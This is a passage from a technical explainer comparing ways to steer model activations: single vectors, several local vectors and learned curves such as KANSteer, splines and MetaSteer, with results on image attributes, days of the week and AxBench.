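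The same path can have a low non-linearity score and a high off-line ratio. A semicircle traversed at a steady speed is only 17% non-linear by this measure, although its midpoint has an off-line ratio of 0.71. A straight path can get a similar score if the speed along it varies. For example, if γ(z) = z³w for z between −1 and 1, every point lies on the line through the origin and w, but the score is still 16%.

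KANSteer can vary the size of the push as well as its direction. A fixed vector adds the same displacement to every patch, while KANSteer can leave a background patch almost unchanged and change a hair patch a lot. Some of its advantage could therefore come from choosing better strengths along a nearly straight path. A fixed direction with a learned strength for each patch would be the right baseline, as it was for the trained module in vision-language models.

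The evaluation also omits an even simpler baseline. It measures pictures at the same five attributes that the method was fitted to, and four ordinary vectors, one from the first attribute to each of the others, would reach all of the average states exactly. Butt and colleagues compare KANSteer only with a single direction, so their results do not show that a smooth curve is better than four vectors.

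Steering beyond the fitted range was meant to show that the curve captures a continuous structure. Trained on only the first three attributes, KANSteer could still produce the last two, and its FID over all five was 61.7, compared with 89.1 for the fixed direction. Outside the training range, however, each coordinate of the decoder becomes a constant times the same function of z, so the path there is a straight line. The result shows that KANSteer extrapolates in a better direction than the fixed one, but not that it can predict how the concept's path curves beyond the training range.

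Some concepts in FLUX may still follow real curves. The hair result is particularly hard to dismiss, because the displacements predicted by the curve had a cosine of 0.88 with the real ones, compared with 0.20 for the line. A curve in FLUX would not contradict the earlier claim that h-space is linear, because that claim concerns a different architecture. Measuring ordered attributes in h-space would test the claim directly.

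### What lies between two states

The value of a curved path depends on whether the states between its endpoints mean anything, and there is usually little meaning between Thursday and Friday. Butt and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues as calling the circles "mostly discontinuous", because the model does not naturally represent states between neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues also found that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. Both can be true if the model can interpret a point between two days but ordinary text rarely produces one.

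Even when a sentence requires a state between two days, that state may not lie on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence and all 21 pairs of days. If the flight leaves on either Monday or Thursday, moving along the circle from one to the other passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, which are both wrong. A state that represents this uncertainty has to favour Monday and Thursday together, so a path through the inside of the circle might work better.

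Wurgaft and colleagues measure naturalness against a curve of ordinary outputs that comes only from questions with one correct answer, so an even split between Monday and Thursday counts as unnatural. Straight steering works poorly for moving through the days in order, but it might be useful for making the model's prediction of the day less certain. Because the model outputs one token at a time, it will usually still name a real day, even if the underlying state is an odd mixture.

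Faults in intermediate states matter more in pictures, because the user sees every one. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video of a car in a valley. When they steered in a straight line between two positions, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end position. Steering along a spline instead moved the car smoothly up the hill.

This division only roughly follows the type of model. Language models also handle quantities with many values, such as character counts and ages, and the straight path did worst on ages. Some visual concepts have only a few useful states, such as the stages from caterpillar to butterfly, since few users will need a picture halfway between a caterpillar and a chrysalis.

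### A line, several lines or a curve

| Method | When to use it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | Only the final state matters, or the measured middle states lie close to the line | Examples of the two ends |
| Several local vectors | There are a few named states, or different groups of inputs need different directions | Examples of each state or group, and a way to tell where an input starts |
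| A curve | The output must be right between the named states, and the bend appears with new wordings | Ordered examples along the whole range, with some held back for testing |

A single vector is a sensible starting point. If the output jumps from one end to the other, the next test is to sweep the strength in smaller steps, because a steep logistic response can make larger steps skip the middle states even on a straight path. A curve is worth considering only if those states still never appear and real examples of them lie off the line for more than one choice of words.

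Several local vectors are often enough even then. Suppose five states are evenly spaced around a semicircle. A single line between the ends is up to one radius away from the arc, while four short lines joining neighbouring states are at most 0.08 of a radius away. The local vectors need no new training, since each is the difference between two averages, as in the character-count experiment. Choosing the right vector is easy when the user wrote the starting attribute into the prompt, but is otherwise harder and requires a probe or a search for the nearest average.

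Local vectors and curves are not enough if the right direction depends on the rest of the prompt instead of the concept's current value. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train small changes to a language model's attention weights, so that the effect on the activations varies with the context. On AxBench, which is scored from 0 to 2, this method beat prompting by 0.06 to 0.65 in all six models they tested. Their comparison with mean-difference vectors suggests that some concepts need this flexibility more than others, but they note that disagreement with one vector does not rule out another fixed direction.

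Fitting a curve takes more data. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each concept, and Butt and colleagues used five pictures from each of 800 starting noises. Splines can need much less data when the concept has a clear order. Wurgaft and colleagues needed only 49 questions for the days of the week. Before collecting a larger dataset, researchers can leave out one middle state, fit both a curve and a set of short lines to the rest, and check which comes closer to the missing state. If the curve isn't clearly better, the short lines are the better choice.
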